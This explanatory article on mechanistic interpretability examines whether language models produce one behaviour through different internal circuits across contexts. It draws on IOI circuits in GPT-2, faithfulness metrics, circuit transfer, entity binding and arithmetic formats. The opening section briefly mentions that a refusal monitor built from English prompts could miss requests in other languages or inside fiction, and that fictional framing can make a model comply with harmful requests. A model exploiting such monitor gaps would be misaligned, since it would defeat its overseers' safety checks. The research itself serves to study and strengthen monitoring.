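# When a language model produces the same behaviour by different internal mechanisms in different contexts

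## What it means for one behaviour to have more than one mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict what comes next in a text. In a typical study, researchers pick one behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They gather prompts that bring it out, then alter the network's internals to find the parts responsible. Those parts, and the information they pass to one another, are the behaviour's mechanism.

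A study that identifies the mechanism behind a behaviour does so only for the prompts it used. Suppose a safety team uses a few hundred short harmful requests in English to find the components that make a chat model refuse, and a colleague wants to build a monitor on those components for the deployed product. The product's users write in Portuguese, paste in forty pages of documents before they ask, or put the request inside a piece of fiction. The model may still refuse in all of those settings, but the monitor could fail, because different components could produce the same refusal. When a change of context preserves the behaviour but changes the components behind it, or the signals those components carry, the model has switched mechanisms.

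### Components and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It carries information between layers but does no computation itself.

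Attention heads and MLP blocks both read from the residual stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. At a given position, it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, then copies information from the high-scoring positions into the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block transforms the vector at one position without using the others. At the last position, the model converts the final stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score that determines how probable that token is as the next one.

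Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends and what it copies are separable. So a head can copy names in every context while different information directs it to the right name in each one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) calls this information a signal, which one component writes into a low-dimensional part of the residual stream and which causes a later head to attend to a particular token.

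### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output and observing how the model's output changes. Replacing it with zeros can cause problems, because zero has no special meaning inside the network and later components may depend on the usual output as a kind of constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeros and instead used the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This method, mean ablation, removes only what varies across those prompts. If the component is a head that outputs names, the average still carries the information that a name is coming, but not which name.

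Another option is activation patching, which replaces the component's value with its value from a run on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) explains this with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

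What activation patching finds depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model stores the language of the text, while the mechanism for recalling the fact might be the same in both runs. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would find the parts that select which attribute of the Colosseum to recall. They also warn that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it and supports no claim about the model outside that distribution. The safety team's problem is an instance of this limit.

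The direction of the copying also affects what the test shows. Copying an activation from a normal run into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two components can each produce the answer alone. Corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. A behaviour can therefore have two mechanisms even on a single prompt, and real models do contain this kind of redundancy.

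### The circuit for indirect object identification

The most studied mechanism in language models is the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the IOI task, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time across 100,000 such sentences. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. This gap, called the logit difference, is the usual measure of performance on the task.

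A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of a behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues described a circuit made up of 26 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. They claimed that it implements a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

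They worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, which changes what one component sends to a chosen receiver and leaves its other outputs unchanged. This identified three heads whose direct effect on the logits favoured the right name. These name-mover heads work at the last token, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the team simulated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For these heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

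Path patching pointed to four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) that lower the name movers' attention to both mentions of "John". They do this by attending to the second "John" and writing information that affects where the name movers attend. When the team patched all four, the name movers' attention to the first "John" increased. The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate-token heads, which are active at the second "John" and attend to the first. They also depend on induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John", where previous-token heads have copied the name.

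The heads pass two signals along this chain, the name itself and the position of its first occurrence, and the position had the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position signal differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place reduced it by less than 8% as much. These early heads therefore mostly transmit the position, which a list of heads would not show.

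This circuit, the best known in the field, is an incomplete description of how the model does the task, even on the prompts that defined it. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP blocks, although knocking out all of them after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. Two heads in the circuit, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. When the team knocked out every name mover at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set they found gave a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

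### Scoring a circuit and comparing two

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit recovers on its own. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the same normalised form:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is a performance measure such as logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and "empty" is the model with everything ablated (in practice, the model run on corrupted prompts). For example, if the full model scores 4.0, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

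Nothing caps the score at 1. If the circuit alone reached 4.7, f would be 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. This happens when the ablated parts were working against the right answer: a researcher who keeps the name movers and leaves out the negative name movers can get a circuit that beats the model, a difficulty that Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved. Ablation can also cut off inputs that mislead the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured 2.59 for the IOI circuit, as a plain ratio of logit differences, on prompts that mention the indirect object three times. A score of 1.2 is as much of a mismatch as 0.8. (The score can go below 0 as well, when the circuit does worse than the empty baseline.)

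The number also depends on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what value to put in
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
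- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Small variations changed the scores a great deal. This is a particular concern when testing a circuit in a new context. Moving from English prompts to Spanish ones, for example, also requires new reference prompts for the ablation, and the choice of those prompts can change the score even if the mechanism stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) adds that faithfulness can rank circuits wrongly. When it compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same automated search method, the circuit that behaved worse on held-out data scored better on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of cases, depending on the method.

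A more basic limit on telling one mechanism from several is that a single high-scoring circuit may combine different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on simple addition and on recalling which object a text has placed in which box. A circuit found using only addition prompts scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while one found using only box prompts scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet the same discovery procedure, run on an even mixture of the two, returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. If someone had labelled the mixture as one task, the high scores would have looked like evidence for one mechanism.

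Researchers compare two circuits directly by counting the edges they share, where an edge is a connection from one component to a later one. The Jaccard overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 300 edges each and share 200, the overlap is 200 / 400 = 0.5, even though each circuit shares two-thirds of its edges with the other. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random circuits of 300 edges would share about three, and an overlap of 0.5 is far above chance. Overlap is still weak evidence about function, because a chain of attention heads can fail if a single connection is missing. Hanna and colleagues compared two search methods whose circuits both contained most of the components in known reference circuits, and one method's circuits were clearly less faithful than the other's. They conclude that overlap is no substitute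 for faithfulness.

### What can happen when the context changes

Nainani and colleagues describe three ways a model might still give the right answer after its prompt is reworded. It may use the same components in the same way, use them differently, or use entirely different ones.

In the simplest case, the same components pass the same signals in both contexts. The safety team's finding then carries over unchanged, and philosophers of science would call the causal relation invariant under the change of context. In IOI, the same heads would pass the same kind of pointer whether the sentence is about a store or a garden.

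The same components can also work with different signals. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) is one of the name movers. Franco and colleagues traced the signals it receives when the answer is the second name in the opening pair, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Several earlier heads had marked "Kelly" with a signal that means roughly "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer was the first name, that mark was no use, and head 9.9 received broader cues about repeated structure. An automated labelling procedure produced these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive, but the numerical difference between the incoming signals does not depend on the labels. Switching off head 9.9 would disrupt the model's answers on both kinds of sentence, while blocking the "second item" signal might disrupt only those where the answer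 is the second name.

Different components may also produce the behaviour in different contexts. Most people mean this by a second mechanism. The difference is usually a matter of degree, since circuits from two versions of a task tend to share many edges even where neither circuit works for the other version (Rai and colleagues found 7 such pairs among 136). The backup name movers are a similar case, except that the prompt stayed the same and the experimenters' knockout caused the substitutes to take over. An ablation can therefore create the change that a researcher is trying to detect.

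Sometimes a new context removes the behaviour instead of changing its mechanism. If a fictional framing gets the model to comply with a harmful request, there is no refusal left to explain. The components that produced refusal in plain requests may not have been triggered, or something else may have outweighed them. This is a different finding from a switch in mechanism, but the scores can blur the two. Suppose the full model scores 0.6 in the new context, barely above an empty baseline of 0.5, and the old circuit scores 0.8. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3, even though the model can hardly do the task. Researchers guard against this by checking behaviour first. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Rai and colleagues left out tasks on which a model's accuracy was poor. Partial loss is harder to handle. When Wang and colleagues added a second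 mention of the indirect object, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from under 1%. An average over such prompts mixes intact behaviour with failure.

### Which changes each method can detect

Five methods supply most of the evidence on mechanism switching. None of them replaces the check that the behaviour is still there.

| Method | Different components | Same components, different signals |
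|---|---|---|
| Circuit transfer | Yes, as a fall in faithfulness | Not if the edges stay the same |
| Per-prompt tracing | Yes | Yes, if the trace records signals |
| Parameter masks | Yes, down to single weights | Only indirectly |
| Direction interventions | Not by themselves | Yes, if the intervention stops working |
| Probes | No | A hint at most |

Circuit transfer means finding a circuit in one context and measuring its faithfulness in another. A drop in faithfulness suggests that the behaviour depends on edges outside the circuit in the new context. A high score doesn't show that the edges carry the same signals in both contexts, because the test leaves the circuit's edges intact whatever they carry. A circuit containing head 9.9 could score well when transferred between the two name orders even if the head's input changed completely.

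Per-prompt tracing reconstructs a separate graph for each prompt. The version by Franco and colleagues also labels each edge with the direction in which its signal lies, so it can distinguish all three cases in which the behaviour survives. However, it records only that an MLP block wrote a signal and does not trace which earlier components caused the block to write it.

Researchers use parameter masks to search for a small set of weights whose removal destroys a behaviour in one context, then check whether removing the same weights destroys it in another. Masks are finer than a list of components, so two masks can select different weights within the same MLP block. It is then unclear whether there are two mechanisms or one block processing different inputs, and a mask doesn't show the activations that would settle the question.

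Intervening on a direction changes a signal in the model's activations, regardless of which components produced it. A direction is a vector in the space of activations. For refusal, researchers compute it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If removing a direction found in English also stops the model refusing in Portuguese, refusal in both languages relies on that signal at the point of intervention, though different components may have produced it in each language. If the model still refuses in Portuguese, the signal there may be different, or the model may bypass it, and researchers can't tell which from the intervention alone.

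A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information in a readable form, but the model may not use it. Success in a new context is therefore compatible with every case above, including the one in which the model represents the request as harmful and complies anyway. A probe that fails in a new context shows only that the activations there differ from those it was trained on.

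## Circuits found on one version of a task and tested on another

To find out whether a circuit carries over from one version of a task to another, researchers run a discovery method on each version and then test both circuits on the same held-out prompts. Call the versions i and j. Rai and colleagues define the shortfall of circuit i on version j as

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is a set of test prompts from version j. If the circuit found on j scores 0.90 there and the one found on i scores 0.60, the shortfall is 0.30. The circuit found on j serves as the yardstick because discovery methods work better on some prompts than on others. A score of 0.60 would be no failure of transfer if the best circuit the same method could find for j also scored 0.60.

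### Extra mentions of a name in IOI

Nainani and colleagues ran an early test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's supposed algorithm drops every repeated name, so they used prompts on which it should fail. They kept the opening clause about John and Mary going to the store, but inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm has none left to output. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", a third mention of "Mary". With one extra mention, the model still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

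The team first ran the original circuit on 200 prompts of each type, without searching for a new one. The middle columns below give the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| One extra mention | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
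| Two extra mentions | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model's lead for the right name falls by almost two-thirds, while the circuit's hardly changes. At face value, scores this far from 1 suggest that GPT-2 small does something quite different on the new prompts. Nainani and colleagues instead traced the gap to the knockout procedure that isolates the circuit. They call the effect S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject (the second "John"). It works like this:

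1. The original circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. In ordinary IOI prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the only path into the duplicate-token and induction heads that mattered began at the second "John". Wang and colleagues kept that path and left out those from other words.
2. To run the circuit alone, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages from reference prompts. In the new prompts, this wipes out whatever the second "Mary" would have sent to those heads.
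3. The heads therefore pass on a duplicate signal for "John" and none for "Mary", although both names are duplicates.
4. The S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The experimenter has in effect decided in advance which name the isolated circuit should suppress. That choice is not built into the full model, so its attention patterns differ. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, responds about equally to the two repeated names in the full model but strongly favours "John" in the isolated circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 and S-inhibition head 8.6 behave the same way. In the circuit, head 8.6 attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary", while in the full model it attends roughly equally to both. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which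 probably explains why the full model still gets most of these prompts right.

The team then restored the missing paths. Adding ten edges that begin at the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621, or 0.765 of the model's. With two extra mentions, adding twenty edges gave a ratio of 0.778. The model does have these edges, although they make the right answer less likely by leading the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well.

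Path patching on the new prompts found the same heads at every stage. The new circuits reuse all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, which make up 92% of the edges in the circuit for one extra mention and 85% in the circuit for two. So GPT-2 small uses the same components with more inputs, but some signals change, and head 8.6 now divides its attention between two names. The new circuits also leave more than a fifth of the model's logit difference unexplained, so there may be components that nobody has identified. The model did better when "Mary" came first, and head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues left the details of how the model chooses between two duplicates to later work.

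### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues applied the transfer test on a much larger scale, with 32 versions of four tasks. Besides IOI and addition, they used entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list of objects in lettered boxes and completes a sentence such as "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list of names. Some versions add people, boxes or numbers. Others change the wording or replace names with labels such as "Person X". Each pair of versions differs in only one respect, so if a circuit fails to transfer, that difference is the only candidate cause.

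They found each circuit on 600 prompts with a gradient-based method that scores every edge, and kept the top 5%. Their graph has a single node for each component rather than a separate one at each token position, so S2 hacking should not arise in the same form. To allow for chance, they drew two random resamples of a version's 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the gap between the two scores that only 5% of the repeats exceeded. Its median was 5.6 percentage points, but it reached 21.9 for one version of entity binding. They count a transfer as a failure if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two versions' noise floors.

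They ran the test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (from Alibaba) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe how two models look things up in lists of boxes. Sequence completion transferred every time in all three models, and no addition pair failed in both directions. The totals in the bottom row would change with a different mix of tasks, so they don't show how often mechanisms differ between versions of a task in general.

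Three of the seven two-way failures come from replacing names with letters in IOI, which broke transfer in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. A fourth failure is in Llama, between IOI prompts with three people and IOI prompts with an extra sentence about the indirect object. The other three involve the last of eight boxes. Circuits failed to transfer between the eighth position and both the third and fourth in Qwen, and between the eighth and the first in Llama. A few of these failures are narrow in one direction. For example, Qwen's circuit for the eighth position fell short on the fourth by 5.9 points, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

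Position also produced the largest drop that the paper singles out. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth-position circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full results put that at 0.80.)

Edge overlap distinguishes these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both. Rai and colleagues also measured a baseline, in which two circuits found on separate halves of the same version's prompts overlap by only 0.58. An overlap of 0.54 is close to what one mechanism produces when researchers look for it twice. Even a much lower overlap need not reflect a real difference in mechanism. In Llama, the circuits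 for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" overlap by 0.35, yet each scores at least 0.90 on the other's prompts.

### What one-way transfer means

Most pairs transferred in one direction only. Rai and colleagues suggest this may be because one mechanism includes the other, or because the two are distinct but share some parts. The GPT-2 circuit for prompts with an extra "Mary" is a clear case of inclusion, since it contains every edge of the original IOI circuit plus ten more. It therefore has everything the original prompts require, but the original circuit lacks some edges that matter on the new prompts.

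Transfer in only one direction can also come from the search itself. For example, in GPT-2, the circuit found on prompts that name the indirect object first scored 0.52 on prompts that name the subject first, where the native circuit scored 0.85. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.55 and the native one 0.59, which counts as successful transfer. The first circuit may be a weak one, since it scored only 0.59 even on its own prompts. The two circuits scored about the same on each other's prompts, but the first fails because it is compared with 0.85, while the second passes because it is compared with 0.59. Fixing the circuit size adds to the problem, because an edge that ranks just inside the top 5% for one version and just outside it for another counts as missing, even if the model uses it in both.

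A circuit also fails the test if it scores too low, but not if it scores too high. When Qwen was asked about the first box, the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 against the native circuit's 0.80, so it passed. In the same model, the circuit found with eight boxes scored 1.98 when there were only two. Like the isolated IOI circuit, these circuits may lack parts that work against the right answer. Fewer transfers would probably succeed if the test also penalised scores that are too high.

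Failure in one direction therefore suggests that the circuit, at that size, leaves out edges that matter for the new version, but it is not enough to show that the model has two mechanisms. Failure in both directions is better evidence, because a weak circuit on one side can't easily explain it. Rai and colleagues claim distinct mechanisms only for the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

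### Why position matters in entity binding

Box prompts require the model to connect two things that occur together in a text and to use that connection later, which researchers call binding. Earlier work on short lists had found that models retrieve the answer by position. Asked "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model works out that pie is in the second clause and fetches the name from there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this account breaks down for longer lists, where models combine three ways of finding the answer:

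- The positional mechanism uses the place of the clause in the list.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner. Asked what Ann loves, it looks for the clause that contains "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because attention in these models only reaches earlier tokens. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" at the position of "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", searching for a name labelled "tea" will therefore find nothing. The model first has to find "tea", which comes after "Tim" and so can hold a pointer back to it, and then follow that pointer.

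On a normal prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts to distinguish them. In one example, the first prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks about Tim. The second reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks about Ann. The team copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. If the copied information is a position (the second clause), the model will answer "jam". If it is the queried name, the model will look up Ann in the first prompt and answer "ale". If it is a pointer to the word "pie", the model will answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

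The answer "pie" might have meant that the patch had carried over the finished answer and not a pointer to it. To check, the team repeated the experiment with "cod", an answer that did not occur in the original prompt. The model did not say "cod", which is consistent with the patch containing a pointer with nothing to point to. When the team patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did say "cod".

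With 20 clauses in the prompt, position alone determined the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, when the patched position was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from clauses near the right one, which suggests that position located the clause only roughly. The other two mechanisms are precise and compensate for this. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its clause, and on the lexical mechanism when it came last.

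Gur-Arieh and colleagues then put the three together in an equation that gives a score Y_i to the candidate answer in clause i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve N around the selected position, whose width σ depends on where that position is in the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to only one clause, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The team fitted the weights and widths to Gemma's responses under patching, then scored the similarity between the predicted and real probabilities from 0 to 1. The full equation scored 0.95 on average. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing every clause equally (0.50).

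The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also held when filler sentences separated the clauses, but as the filler grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

This helps explain why circuits for different box positions don't transfer. A circuit found only on questions about the last box might contain mostly the edges that serve the positional mechanism, while a question about the fourth box also needs the edges that serve the other two mechanisms. This account fits the failures in Qwen between middle positions and the last one. It fits the failure in Llama between the first and eighth positions less well, because the positional mechanism should dominate at both ends. It also doesn't explain why edge overlap in Qwen falls steadily with distance,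 from 0.60–0.76 between neighbours to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions, instead of rising again at the far end. Perhaps the model needs different edges to represent "first" and "last". The patching experiments can't settle this, because they replace the whole residual stream at one token, which shows which signals are present but not which components wrote them.

All three mechanisms operate at once on the same prompt, and how much each contributes changes as the question moves down the list. It would therefore also be misleading to say that the model switches from one to another.

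### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed prompts from different tasks to find several circuits, including the combined one for addition and box prompts in Llama. In GPT-2, the circuit found on sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the fully ablated model, and the circuit found on IOI scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two scored 0.63 on both. When IOI prompts made up only 30% of the mixture, the resulting circuit did 88% as well on IOI as one found on IOI prompts alone.

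The effect held for all ten combinations of task pair and model with the main discovery method, and also when edges were ablated one at a time, which was practical only for GPT-2. With a cruder gradient method, two of nine combinations behaved differently. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on boxes, so the method had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. Merging therefore happens often, but not always.

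Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, clusters the prompts before searching for circuits. Ordinary discovery gives each edge a score on every prompt, averages the scores across prompts and builds one circuit from the averages. Rai and colleagues keep the scores for each prompt separate. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total score and compress the list to 20 numbers. They then group prompts with similar numbers and search for a circuit in each group. The clustering uses no information about which task or version a prompt came from.

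The method separates different tasks well. It sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 into seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs of versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts, and 87% to 99% of the box prompts, landed in clusters dominated by one version. But the circuits from those clusters showed a clear division of labour in only four of the seven cases, and a weaker one in a fifth. Random splits of the prompts also produced a division in two of the seven cases.

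For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. In these within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters to match the number of versions, because the automatic rule produced too many. Someone with an unlabelled set of real prompts wouldn't know that number. Prompts that look alike may also cluster together even when the same mechanism handles all of them. For example, two of the GPT-2 clusters consisted of letter prompts, but only one yielded a circuit that worked best on letters. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, and the results support little more than that. Franco and colleagues, who had also found more than one circuit for IOI, go further and trace each prompt separately.

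### Circuit stability in addition

A model that used one method for a task throughout might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar cases. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. It starts from a soft circuit, which gives every edge e a number instead of including or excluding it:

c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)]

M is the model, L measures its performance and E is the average over a subtask's prompts, so c(e) is the average change in performance from ablating edge e. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the edges by c(e) in each and computes Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if this correlation is at least α.

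Stability applies the same comparison to a whole task, which can be divided into subtasks in different ways. Addition, for example, can be divided by the number of digits. For each division, Sun averages the correlation over pairs of subtasks, giving common subtasks more weight. The model is ε-circuit stable if all these averages exceed a chosen threshold ε.

In the main case study, Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, with one subtask for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. With α at 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that had fully learned addition could treat a seven-digit number plus a two-digit one the same way as the reverse. Gemma's edge rankings differed between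 the two orders, and its accuracy was generally higher with the longer number first. In some cases, swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%.

The number of mechanisms depends on the threshold, α. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and as α approaches 1 each becomes its own family. Most of the splitting occurs between 0.58 and 0.79, but nothing in the data marks where in that range a difference of degree becomes a difference of mechanism. The correlation also weights every edge's rank equally, including those of tens of thousands of edges that may hardly matter. Sun accepts that two different soft circuits could carry out the same algorithm, but considers the duplication a weakness in the model, arguing that a simpler model should generalise better.

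This comparison shows that edge rankings and accuracy change together as the numbers get longer or swap positions, but it never runs one family's circuit on another family's problems. Sun describes a causal link between rankings and accuracy as a possibility. In a second case study, on logical expressions, Sun argues that a model should use a different circuit when parentheses can change the answer, so different circuits aren't always a bad sign.

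### Addition in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, changed the format of the numbers themselves and made predictions about individual problems. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian. The models had to answer directly after seeing one worked example. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

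The usual methods for finding a circuit search for the parts that favour the correct answer, which is of little use when the model mostly answers incorrectly. De Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers instead. They ran each problem alongside a copy with the signs flipped ("44 − 22 =") and estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original over its answer to the copy, whether or not those answers were right. Their circuits are sets of individual MLP units at the last token of the prompt, with no attention heads or edges. The numeric circuit is the 1% of units that contributed most on problems written in digits.

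The numeric circuit's average Jaccard overlap was 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shared far more units with the numeric one than expected by chance. Models were also more accurate on the formats with more overlap. Across the 13 models, those whose numeric and English circuits overlapped more were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (r = 0.58) and not statistically significant in Italian.

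For individual problems, the team added up the contributions of the numeric circuit's units, a total they call loading. Correct answers had higher loading than incorrect ones in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. Accuracy was close to zero at low loading. It was higher at high loading, but the models still often failed. The numeric circuit therefore seems close to necessary for solving a problem in words, but far from sufficient. For example, a model might use the circuit and still misread a number word or make an error when writing out the result.

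De Varda and colleagues checked this with an intervention, since loading is only a gradient-based estimate. While a model read the sign-flipped problem, they overwrote the numeric circuit's units with their values from the original problem and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. The preference moved further on problems that the model had answered correctly. The correlation between the size of this shift and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random sets of units.

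The near-zero accuracy at low loading suggests that these models have no second working mechanism for sums in words. If they had one, some correct answers should come with little contribution from the numeric circuit, and hardly any do. So a failure in Spanish looks more like a failure to engage the usual mechanism than a switch to another. This evidence covers only MLP units at the last token, however. Attention heads could still differ between formats, as could the parts of the network that turn "cuarenta y cuatro" into a quantity. Results from Llama-3.1-8B hint that this conversion does differ. When the team balanced accuracy across formats, the circuit from any format predicted success in any other, but circuits from one verbal format predicted success in another verbal format better than in digits.

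By contrast, the verbal addition prompts used by Rai and colleagues, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", kept the digits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, circuits found with one wording scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on prompts with another. The mechanism seems to depend little on the wording around the numbers but a good deal on the form of the numbers.

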